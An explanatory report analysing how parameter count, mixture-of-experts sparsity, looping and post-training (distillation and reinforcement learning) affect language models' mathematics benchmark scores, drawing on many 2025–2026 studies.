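A larger panel of models can detect a moderate effect. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models from five families on a task from psychology. In each of 192 short passages, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, sometimes while the first is away. The study compared the probabilities a model gave to the two locations as the ending of a sentence about where the first character thinks the object is or will look for it. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best models reached 74.5%. People scored about 82.7%.

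Trott and colleagues then predicted accuracy from the logarithm of parameter count, the logarithm of training tokens and whether a model had been instruction-tuned. Together, the three explained 44% of the variance in accuracy (R² = 0.44). Only parameter count was statistically significant, and a tenfold increase in it was associated with a gain of about 8 points in accuracy (standard error 2). The most accurate models had 13B parameters, though the sample went up to at least 32B.

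This is better evidence than the nine-model panel because the sample is larger and the regression adjusts for two other differences between models. However, the 41 models come from five families, and models in a family share data and methods, so they are not independent cases. The task is also very different from mathematics, and the models completed a sentence without writing out long reasoning. The result shows that size can have a clear effect across families, but not how large that effect is on a contest exam.

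### Confounding and selection

Even a large sample can mislead if size goes together with something else that affects accuracy. Suppose that accuracy rises by b points per tenfold increase in size, and that another factor adds c points for each unit of that factor. If the factor itself rises by d units per tenfold increase in size, a line fitted to size alone will have the slope

fitted slope = b + c × d

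The extra term, c × d, is the bias from confounding. It can be positive or negative.

Release date can bias the slope in either direction. Newer models tend to be better at a given size, so c is positive. In the IMO-AnswerBench sample, four of the eight models above 100B came out in 2026, compared with two of the 12 smaller ones, so d is positive and the slope of 13.8 probably overstates the effect of size. In Beesetty's panel, the two largest models, Mixtral-8x7B and Yi-34B, both date from 2023, while the best, Phi4-reasoning, came out in 2025. The larger models' age probably hides some of the effect of size in that panel.

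Reasoning tuning is an even bigger influence in that panel. The three reasoning-tuned models averaged 43.0% and the other six 10.1%. In a calculation from Beesetty's figures, reasoning tuning accounts for about 66% of the variation in accuracy and the logarithm of size for about 5%. Size may still matter among models with similar tuning. The 32B version of DeepSeek-R1 in the panel solved 40.6% of the problems and the 14B version 34.3%, although two models can't establish a trend. Beesetty warns that size, reasoning tuning and the unrecorded numerical precision of the weights all vary together in the panel. Xu and colleagues describe all 20 models in the IMO-AnswerBench regression as reasoning models. That similarity is probably one of the main reasons size explains so much more there.

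Mixing base models with post-trained ones has a similar effect. In *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), experts marked 17 models' answers to 236 questions on linguistics, logic and literature. DeepSeek V3 Base, with 671B parameters, received 2.7% of the available marks on the questions used for the main comparisons, and its post-trained version received 40.5%. At 14B, a Mistral base model received 2.5% and its instruction-tuned version 34.9%. When a base model at the top of the size range scores near zero, it lowers any correlation between size and score, whatever the effect of size among post-trained models.

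Across all 17 models, Foster and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between size and average mark. That figure relies on estimated sizes for three proprietary models, which also took the top three places. Among the 14 open-weight models, no correlation with size was statistically significant. But with only 14 models, a correlation has to be above about 0.53 to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

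Foster and colleagues emphasise that parameter count had no significant association with the number of partly correct answers, with or without the proprietary models. This is a poor test of whether larger models are better. Each answer received 0, 1 or 2, and a better model turns some zeros into ones and some ones into twos, so the number of ones could stay the same while the average mark rises. The average is a more useful measure, but it doesn't settle whether larger open-weight models are better.

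A narrow range of sizes also lowers R², and a formula shows by how much. If V is the variance of log₁₀(N) in the sample and s² is the variance of the scores around the line, then

R² = b²V / (b²V + s²)

V is about 0.79 for the 20 models in the IMO-AnswerBench regression, but only 0.09 for the eight models above 100B, which differ in size by a factor of about eight. If the slope and scatter were the same in both groups, R² would fall from 0.71 for the 20 models to about 0.2 for the eight. The actual figure for the eight is 0.08 because the slope is flatter among the large models.

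Choosing models by their scores can also hide the effect of size. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (Pyeon, Heo and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models featured on an AIME 2025 leaderboard. A small model usually gets onto such a list only if it is very good for its size, so the relationship between size and accuracy is likely to be weaker on the list than in a sample of all models.

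The exam is otherwise a strong test because its questions could not have been in the training data. Pyeon and colleagues transcribed the 46 questions, began testing within two hours of their publication, and used only models released before the exam. GPT-OSS-20B scored 95.7, while Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, which has about twelve times as many total parameters, scored 89.1. The researchers concluded that larger models generally score higher but that the trend is "far from strictly linear".

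Those two models differ by only three questions. The scores in the paper match simple shares of the 46 questions, so 95.7 corresponds to 44 correct answers and 89.1 to 41. When the researchers gave the instructions in English and kept the questions in Korean, both models scored 93.5. The same change raised MiniMax M2 from 82.6 to 97.8, a difference of seven questions. The exam is good evidence that a 20B model can match much larger ones on new school-level problems, but not that it is better.

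The exam results also can't measure the overall effect of size, because leaving out one model changes the correlation from about zero to moderately negative. The paper lists 13 models as open-weight and gives their active parameters. The correlation between the logarithm of those sizes and the scores with Korean instructions is 0.01. Without Llama 4 Maverick, which scored only 21.7, it is −0.46.

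The paper's plot of accuracy against size also includes closed models, whose undisclosed sizes Pyeon and colleagues estimated partly from the models' reported performance. If a high score leads researchers to assume a large size, the plot will show a link between the two even if none exists. Correlations that include guessed sizes are best left out of any estimate of how closely accuracy follows parameter count.

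### What data and architecture add

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) measured differences between models other than size and tested how much they improve predictions. It covered 92 base models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, and excluded mixture-of-experts models and models with further post-training.

For each model, the researchers recorded details of its architecture and the mix of text in its training data, such as the shares of code, books and web pages. Developers often don't publish that mix, so the researchers also had the models write thousands of texts without a prompt and used a language model to sort them by type. On average, the types of text a model wrote matched its known training data well.

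They then trained programs to predict benchmark scores from these features. The programs combined many small decision trees, which can capture curves and thresholds that a straight line would miss. One version used only parameter count and the number of training tokens, and another could also use the other features. Liu and colleagues tested both versions on language models they had left out of the training data. The table shows the average error in percentage points for four benchmarks. HumanEval is a programming test, and Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

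| Benchmark | Always guessing the median | Log-linear formula, size and tokens | Trees, size and tokens | Trees, all features | Reduction from the added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 15.65 | 11.03 | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16% |
| MMLU (5-shot) | 12.25 | 8.39 | 3.97 | 3.54 | 11% |
| HumanEval | 11.79 | 8.61 | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |
| Lambada | 16.89 | 9.60 | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |

Across all the benchmarks, the extra features reduced the error by between about 3% and 28%. On GSM8K, size and training tokens cut the error from 15.65 points to 6.04, and all the other features together removed less than one more point. Replacing the log-linear formula with decision trees that used the same two inputs removed 5 points. Changing the shape of the relationship therefore reduced the error on GSM8K more than adding details of data and architecture did. This fits the flat stretches and sudden rises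 in accuracy that other studies have found on the same test.

The most useful extra features mainly described the training data. Models with more than about 20–25% code in their training text tended to do better on HumanEval and worse on several tests of everyday language. A share of 15–25% seemed to balance the two. Liu and colleagues checked some of these patterns by training 460-million-parameter models on different mixes, and the results largely agreed. Architectural choices unrelated to size had minor effects.

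The gain from the added features may be slightly overstated, because the researchers selected features by how much they reduced the error on the same models. The comparison also does not isolate parameter count, since even the simpler version used the number of training tokens. Few of the models had more than 50B parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the largest ones.

Liu and colleagues studied only base models, which is the biggest limitation here. They even dropped the MATH benchmark because few of their models solved any of it. Their results show that, before post-training, data mix and architecture modestly improve predictions based on size and training tokens. The results cannot show how much post-training would add, and post-training put VibeThinker-3B 30 points above the line.

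## What counts as size when a model uses only part of its weights?

The IMO-AnswerBench regression used total parameters, but 10 of its 20 models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Using active parameters instead lowers R² from 0.71 to 0.37, so in that sample total parameters alone predict accuracy better than active parameters alone. Controlled experiments show that active parameters also matter, particularly for mathematics.

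### How a token reaches its experts

Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. An MoE layer has several feed-forward networks, the experts, and a small router. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, set out the usual procedure:

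1. The token arrives as a vector x, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix to get one score, sᵢ, for each expert.
2. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and skips the others.
3. It converts the k scores into weights that add up to 1, using gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where the sum covers only the chosen experts. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give weights of 0.73 and 0.27.
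4. Each chosen expert processes x, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of their results.

Each layer has its own router, which selects experts separately for each token. During training, routers can start sending most tokens to a few experts, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven use.

All the experts have to stay in memory because the next token might use any of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47B total parameters and 13B active ones and uses two of its eight experts in each layer. The six idle experts make up the 34B difference, so each expert has about 5.7B parameters across all the layers, and the parts that every token uses have under 2B. At two bytes per weight, the model needs 94 GB of memory. But processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, or 26 billion, the same as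 in a 13B dense model.

Doubling the number of experts would raise Mixtral's total parameter count to about 92B and leave the computation per token almost unchanged. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) makes the same point about MoE models in general. In practice, according to the research group Epoch AI, an MoE model runs more efficiently than a dense model with the same total parameters and less efficiently than one with the same active parameters.

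### How the choice changes a comparison

In the Korean exam tests by Pyeon and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B scored 95.7, close to the top score of over 97 by Qwen3-235B-A22B. The Qwen model has more than ten times as many total parameters, but uses only about six times as many per token (22B versus 3.6B).

Counting active instead of total parameters can reverse which of two models is larger. GPT-OSS-120B has 117B total parameters and 5.1B active ones. It is more than four times as large as the dense Qwen3.5-27B by total parameters, but less than a fifth as large by active parameters. If the two scored the same, either could be described as a small model matching a larger one.

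A common rule of thumb takes the geometric mean of the two counts as the size of an equivalent dense model:

equivalent size ≈ √(total × active)

The geometric mean of the active and total parameter counts is their midpoint on a logarithmic axis. It is √(47 × 13), or about 25B, for Mixtral and √(235 × 22), or about 72B, for Qwen3-235B-A22B. For GPT-OSS-120B it is 24B, slightly below the size of Qwen3.5-27B.

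The rule is informal, and the evidence for it is weak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes Mixtral as matching Llama 2 70B, a dense model almost three times as large as the rule predicts. But the two models come from different developers, so better training may explain the difference. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compared MoE models with dense models from the same families, using small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. This test doesn't measure mathematical ability either. Two MoE models behaved like dense models whose size fell between their active and total parameter counts, closer to the total on a log scale, so the rule would underestimate them.

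*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) allows a more quantitative check, on loss. Total parameters alone predicted loss with an R² of 0.926, compared with 0.641 for active parameters alone. The fitted formula makes loss proportional to

N_total^(−0.052) × s^0.018 × n^0.005

where n is the number of experts and s is n divided by the number used per token. Setting s and n to 1 describes a dense model, so the formula implies an equivalent dense size for any MoE model. Mixtral, with s = 4 and n = 8, comes out at about 24B, very close to the rule's 25B. Qwen3-235B-A22B uses 8 of 128 experts and comes out at about 56B, well below the rule's 72B. Both figures stretch the formula beyond the models behind it, so they show only that the rule is not absurd.

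The 20 models in the IMO-AnswerBench regression allow a rough comparison of these size measures on mathematics. Developers report active parameter counts of 3.6B for GPT-OSS-20B, 3B for Nemotron-3-Nano, 5.1B for GPT-OSS-120B, 10B for MiniMax M2.7, 22B and 17B for the two large Qwen models, 37B for both DeepSeek models, 40B for GLM-5 and 32B for Kimi K2.5. R² is 0.71 for total parameters, 0.65 for the geometric mean of total and active parameters, and 0.37 for active parameters. A regression on both counts together raises it only to 0.73.

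This comparison is somewhat biased toward total parameters. The active counts range only from 3B to 40B, and a narrow range lowers R². The models with the most total parameters also tend to be newer. Still, results within the Qwen3 family also suggest that total parameters are the better measure, since Qwen3-235B-A22B beat the dense 32B model on AIME 2025 with fewer active parameters.

### What happens to loss when only sparsity changes

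Comparisons of released models can't separate the two counts from everything else that differs between developers. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, therefore trained their own MoE models and varied the sparsity, the share of experts that a token does not use, from 0 to 98%. They compared models with equal training compute, which is roughly

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

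A model with half the active parameters can train on twice as many tokens for the same compute. At every budget tested, higher sparsity led to a lower loss. As sparsity rose, the best model at each level had more total parameters and fewer active ones. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern in new runs at five budgets.

The result assumes unlimited memory. When Abnar and colleagues also held total parameters fixed, sparsity helped only up to a point, and a dense design was best at most budgets for models below about 500 million parameters. Larger models can gain from sparsity even when memory is limited. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), based on over 280 training runs, concluded that MoE models can use memory more efficiently than dense ones.

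The theoretical worst-case error bounds in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) scale with active parameters much as they do for dense models, and adding experts barely changes them. But in the paper's experiments, large pools of experts improved performance in ways the bounds do not capture.

A model with lower loss is not necessarily better at mathematics. Abnar and colleagues did not test their models on mathematics, but they found that among models with the same loss, sparsity made little difference to most tasks, while denser models did better at reading comprehension. They suspected that tasks like reading comprehension need more computation per token.

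### Does mathematics follow active or total parameters?

To test this, Nakamura and colleagues trained MoE models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, 2 to 16 of which were active for each token. All the models were trained on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics.

Adding experts steadily lowered the training loss and improved answers to trivia questions. On GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell, even as the loss kept improving. Among models with equal loss, those that used more experts per token did better on GSM8K. For the same computation per token, sparser models scored higher when the number of active parameters was small, but denser models scored higher when it was large.

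The researchers traced the decline partly to a shortage of data. Accuracy peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6B parameters for 125 billion tokens. In larger models, each expert gets too little training. Neither reinforcement learning nor taking the most common of 128 answers removed the decline. It also persisted when they removed training data derived from GSM8K, although the pattern after reinforcement learning changed somewhat.

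Large open-weight models are often far from that limit. Qwen3's 235B model trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 150 per total parameter. Nakamura and colleagues note that more data could favour sparser models, even for reasoning.

*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) supports that expectation. The researchers trained models with 0.3B, 0.6B and 1.0B active parameters. At each size, adding experts improved the average score on GSM8K and BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks. Active parameters and training compute stayed the same, so the extra total parameters must account for the gain. With equal compute, a model with 0.3B active and 1.3B total parameters also beat a 1.0B dense model, though it trained on more than three times as many tokens.

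These findings are compatible with Nakamura and colleagues' results, because the 1.3B model was trained on over 200 tokens per total parameter. Together, the two studies suggest that more total parameters improve mathematics accuracy when there is enough data to train them, and that more active parameters improve it even when the loss is the same. Both studies used small models and mostly grade-school problems, so neither shows how much each count matters on olympiad problems.

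### A current example: MiniCPM5

On December 2, 2026, Artificial Analysis published an article comparing a new Chinese MoE model, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, with two rivals on the firm's general index. These scores may not be on the same scale as the older Qwen3.5 scores, since the firm sometimes revises the index.

| Model | Total | Active | Geometric mean | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15B | 2.77B | 6.4B | 11 |
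| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B | 36B | about 4B | 12B | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 30B | about 30B | 30B | 6 |

The active parameter count for Muse Glimmer, a Meta model, follows from Artificial Analysis' statement that MiniCPM5 has 91% fewer active parameters. MiniCPM5 scores higher than Muse Glimmer despite being smaller by all three measures, so no definition of size can explain the result. The higher score is probably due to differences in training. Of the two MoE models, the one that is larger by all three measures also scores higher. MiniCPM5's result looks more impressive when size means active parameters, because it has half of Muse Glimmer's total parameters but less than a tenth of its active ones.

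### Looped models

MoE models do less computation per token than their total size suggests, while looped models do more because they pass the data through the same layers several times before choosing each token. Reusing the layers doesn't increase the memory their weights take up. Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight looped model from Thinking Machines Lab, scores 20 on the index also used for MiniCPM5.

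Chen and colleagues measure the computation by an unrolled parameter count:

unrolled parameters = active parameters + (R − 1) × looped parameters

where R is the number of passes. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, introduced Ouro, a family of looped models from ByteDance and several universities. The smaller one has 1.4B parameters in 24 layers and makes four passes. Nearly all of its weights are in the loop, so its unrolled count is a little over 5B.

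Ouro's 1.4B base model scored 82.4 on MATH-500 after four passes, compared with 59.6 for the Qwen3-4B base model. This comparison overstates the benefit of looping, because the last stage of Ouro's pretraining included many worked solutions. The Qwen scores also look low. Zhu and colleagues measured 72.9 on GSM8K for Qwen3-4B, while Qwen's report gives 87.8, which is higher than Ouro's 78.9.

The effective size of the reasoning-tuned models also depends on whose baseline scores are used. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Ouro-1.4B scored 46.3 on AIME 2025, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 22.0 and Qwen3-4B scored 51.3. Those scores would give Ouro-1.4B an effective size of about 3.5B. Qwen reports higher scores for its two models, 36.8 and 65.6, which would reduce the effective size to about 2.3B. Ouro-2.6B scored 50.3, well below the 66.7 that Zhu and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B. Looping seems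 to help, but probably by less than the two- to threefold gain in parameter efficiency they report.

Changing the number of passes shows how much accuracy can vary while the weights stay the same. The last column is for a looped MoE model with 0.3B active and 1.3B total parameters, trained by Chen and colleagues.

| Passes | Ouro-1.4B, AIME 2025 | Ouro-2.6B, AIME 2025 | Looped MoE, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
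| 1 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 40.7 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 43.3 | 50.7 | 41.0 |
| 4 | 46.3 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| 5 | 47.0 | 49.3 | 41.2 |
| 8 | 38.0 | 24.3 | – |

Ouro was trained to use four passes, so its one-pass scores are not a fair stand-in for those of an ordinary model of the same size. The gains from extra passes soon stop, and running Ouro well beyond the four passes used in training lowers its accuracy.

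The unrolled count, which treats every pass as new parameters, overstates what looping adds. Chen and colleagues fitted loss formulas to dense looped models with up to eight passes, then used them to predict the loss at 16 passes. The formula that used the unrolled count had a typical error of 0.26, compared with 0.009 for one in which the benefit of extra passes levels off.

With four passes through the same weights, a looped mixture-of-experts (MoE) model scored 41.5 on GSM8K, nearly matching the 42.9 of an ordinary MoE model about twice its size. Both had equal training compute, but the looped model used about 1.5 times as much computation per token. Repeated passes add computation but no room to store facts, and the looped model scored far lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, with 27.1 against the larger model's 39.8.

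## How does training let a small model match a much larger one?

VibeThinker-3B keeps up with DeepSeek V3.2 mainly because of its post-training. It learned from solutions that stronger models had written, then trained by attempting problems whose answers a program could check. The difference between total and active parameters cannot explain the result, because VibeThinker-3B is a dense model and DeepSeek V3.2 is about twelve times larger even by active parameters.

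The scores below come from Xu and colleagues. They are for single attempts, without the claim-level voting that raises VibeThinker-3B's scores further.

| Model | Total parameters | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 41.0 | 26.0 | 28.7 | 41.7 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 94.3 | 89.3 | 76.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 84.0 | 73.8 | 48.7 | 76.2 |
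| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 94.2 | 90.2 | 78.3 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 95.8 | 97.9 | 82.5 | 86.0 |

VibeThinker-3B scores within 2 points of DeepSeek V3.2 on all three mathematics tests, which is too close to say which model is better. It trails GLM-5 by 8.6 points on HMMT and 6.1 on IMO-AnswerBench. On GPQA Diamond, which requires more knowledge, VibeThinker-3B trails DeepSeek V3.2 by 12 points. It also trails Qwen3.5-4B there by 6 points, even though it beats that model by almost 28 on IMO-AnswerBench.

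### How Sina Weibo trained VibeThinker-3B

Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company, started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Alibaba's base model for programming. The team collected mathematics problems with trustworthy answers and programming problems with working tests, then rewrote them to produce new ones. The new problems had no official answers, so the team had stronger teacher models attempt each one several times and treated the most common answer as correct.

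The teachers also wrote several full solutions to each problem, so that the student would see more than one way to solve it. The team then filtered out repetitive text, badly posed problems, solutions with wrong answers, and anything that overlapped with the test benchmarks.

Two stages of supervised distillation followed. This kind of distillation works like pretraining, except that the student model learns to predict a teacher model's solutions to problems. A solution of 10,000 tokens gives the student 10,000 predictions to learn from.

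The first stage made five passes through the whole filtered collection, and the second made two passes through a harder subset. To select the subset, the team dropped solutions shorter than 5,000 tokens, had the older VibeThinker-1.5B try each problem eight times, and kept only the problems it failed at least six times.

The team saved copies of the model during both stages. For each subject, it chose the copy that produced the most valid solutions over repeated attempts, even if another copy was more accurate on a single attempt. It then merged the weights of the chosen copies into one model. The team wanted a model that could solve a problem in many ways before reinforcement learning began.

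Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no teacher's solution. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Xu and colleagues used a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

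Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the problem. The team therefore removed problems that the model always or never solved. It multiplied the advantages for each remaining problem q by a weight:

w(q) = exp(−γD(p(q)‖0.5))

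Here p(q) is the share of the group's answers that are right, and γ is a positive constant. D measures how far that share is from one half. *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, the report on VibeThinker-1.5B, defines it as

D(p‖0.5) = p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)

If the model solves a problem half the time, both logarithms are 0, so D is 0 and the weight is 1. For a success rate of 0.95, D is 0.95 × 0.642 − 0.05 × 2.303, or 0.495, and the weight is exp(−0.495γ). Xu and colleagues do not give the value of γ, but the weight would be 0.61 if γ were 1 and 0.08 if it were 5. A success rate of 0.05 gives the same weights. The formula therefore gives more weight to problems at the edge of the model's ability than to those that are very easy or very hard for it.

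Even without the weight, GRPO favors problems with success rates near 0.5. For a success rate of p, the average size of the advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.95. With γ = 1, the weight lowers the value at 0.95 to 0.27.

The team trained the 3B model on mathematics first, then code, then science, with a limit of 64,000 tokens throughout. It had trained the 1.5B model with a shorter limit at first and raised the limit later. When the team tried this on the 3B model, the short limit damaged the model's long reasoning, and later training did not fully repair it.

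The last phase of the mathematics training rewarded brevity by shifting reward from longer correct answers to shorter ones, while wrong answers stayed at 0. If a group had two correct answers, of 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, their rewards would become 1.2 and 0.8.

Training on one subject after another can weaken what a model learned earlier. To limit this, the team saved a copy of the model after each subject, then trained a single student model on correct solutions from all three copies, a method called self-distillation. The team preferred solutions to which the student still gave a fairly low probability, because it could learn more from them. It excluded those with the lowest probabilities, which could be formatting errors or other noise.

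The last stage was reinforcement learning on instructions. Programs checked explicit requirements, such as the format or the number of items, and other models scored open-ended answers.

### The models that led to it

Microsoft's Phi series, which began in 2023, relied heavily on curated and synthetic text to strengthen small models. In the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft credits such data for a 3.8B model that beat most models up to twice its size on a programming test. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open-weight reasoning model from late 2024, scored 50.0 on AIME 2024 in DeepSeek's tests.

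DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 on the same exam in January 2025 and became the usual standard of comparison. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes two 14B Microsoft models as comparable with DeepSeek-R1 or better on mathematics. Scores collected in *Tiny Model, Big Logic* suggest a less close match. Phi-4-reasoning trails DeepSeek-R1 by 63.1 to 70.0 on AIME 2025 but leads by 43.8 to 41.7 on HMMT 2025. In August 2025, the 4B model Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 scored 81.3 on AIME 2025.

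VibeThinker-1.5B followed in November 2025. The table compares it with its own base model and with the original DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 1.5B | 6.7 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 16.4 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5B | 80.3 | 74.4 | 50.4 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 79.8 | 70.0 | 41.7 | 71.5 |

Post-training added 70 points on AIME 2025. Some of that gain may come from better use of knowledge the base model already had. The base model's GPQA score is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests it often failed to give a usable answer.

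The reported cost of training VibeThinker-1.5B was about $7,800, for 3,900 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour. The same report lists DeepSeek-R1's post-training at $294,000. Both figures leave out pretraining, which Alibaba had already paid for in VibeThinker's case. The $7,800 also excludes the cost of developing the models whose solutions VibeThinker learned from.

The 3B model scored 89.3 on HMMT 2025, almost 39 points more than the 1.5B. The gap doesn't show the effect of doubling the parameter count alone, because the team also changed the base model, the data and much of the training.

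### Distillation or reinforcement learning alone

VibeThinker-3B had both kinds of training, so we cannot tell from its scores which one mattered more. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a test of each separately at 32B. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science, and compared the result with its 32B distilled model, which had no reinforcement learning.

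| 32B model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on every test, by more than 25 points on AIME 2024. The reinforcement learning run did about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, so its results were not unusually poor.

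Reinforcement learning alone worked far better on a larger model, raising the 671B DeepSeek-V3 base model from 15.6 to 77.9 on AIME 2024. The 32B model came within about 5 points of that by learning from DeepSeek-R1, which uses the same 671B base. In these experiments, size mattered much more for discovering good solutions than for learning from them.

*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to only 920 past AIME problems, outperformed three public reinforcement learning runs on the same base model. Those runs had typically used tens of thousands of problems. The comparison may overstate distillation's advantage, however, because past AIME problems are very good preparation for AIME.

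*Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reported scores after each training stage for a 3.8B model, close in size to VibeThinker-3B. The preference stage trained the model to favour correct solutions over incorrect ones.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini before reasoning training | 10.0 | 71.8 | 36.9 |
| Distillation on a large collection | 30.0 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
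| Distillation on a selected subset | 43.3 | 89.3 | 48.3 |
| Preference training | 50.0 | 93.6 | 49.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.5 | 94.6 | 52.0 |

The two distillation stages account for 33.3 of the 47.5 points gained on AIME 2024, or 70%, and reinforcement learning for 7.5 points, or 16%. Those shares depend on the order of the stages, since each one builds on the last, and they come from only three runs of a 30-problem exam. But they are consistent with DeepSeek's finding that most of the improvement in small models comes from distillation.

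### Why small models once looked like poor students

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, had reached a much less hopeful conclusion about distillation. They trained ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH. Some students learned from long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, others from short solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. These are the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

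| Student | After long solutions | After short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Student models with 3B parameters or fewer did better when trained on short solutions, while larger ones did better with long solutions. The Llama students showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues attributed it mainly to the limited capacity of small models. Yet VibeThinker-3B is the same size as one of the students that struggled with long solutions, and the second stage of its supervised training used only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens.

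The amount of data probably explains most of the conflict. Xu, Peng and colleagues trained Phi-4-Mini separately on two public sets, each with no more than about 1,000 long solutions. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 10.0 to 6.7 with one set and to 3.0 with the other. Their full recipe, which used about 10 million solutions to 1.6 million problems, raised it to 57.5. DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model, which scored 83.9 on MATH-500, learned from 800,000 samples, over a hundred times as many as Li and colleagues used. Training on a small number of long solutions seems to disrupt the way a small model already solves problems without teaching it a better one.

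The starting model also matters. Li and colleagues found a much smaller disadvantage for a 1.5B Qwen model specialized in mathematics, and suggested that small general models lack the necessary background knowledge. VibeThinker-1.5B also started from a mathematics model. In Li and colleagues' study, the 3B student did better on a mix of long and short solutions than on either kind alone, averaging 45.9 with one long solution for every four short ones. Their results are therefore still useful to anyone with only a few thousand examples, but they do not establish a fixed limit on what a 3B model can learn.

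### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that the model already produces occasionally. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of containing a correct one, and a group of 128 has a 72% chance. A larger group doesn't help if the model can never solve the problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal proof of this limit. Researchers therefore disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or brings out abilities the base model already has.

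Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each attempt, the expected value is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@128 is 92%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to 0% on the second, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@128 falls to 50%.

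Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in several model families. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem but worse with tens or hundreds. One 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points on Minerva, a set of university-level problems, when each had 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 but lowered pass@256. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but somewhat reduces their variety. By contrast, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model as the number of attempts increased, which suggests that it had learned to solve new problems.

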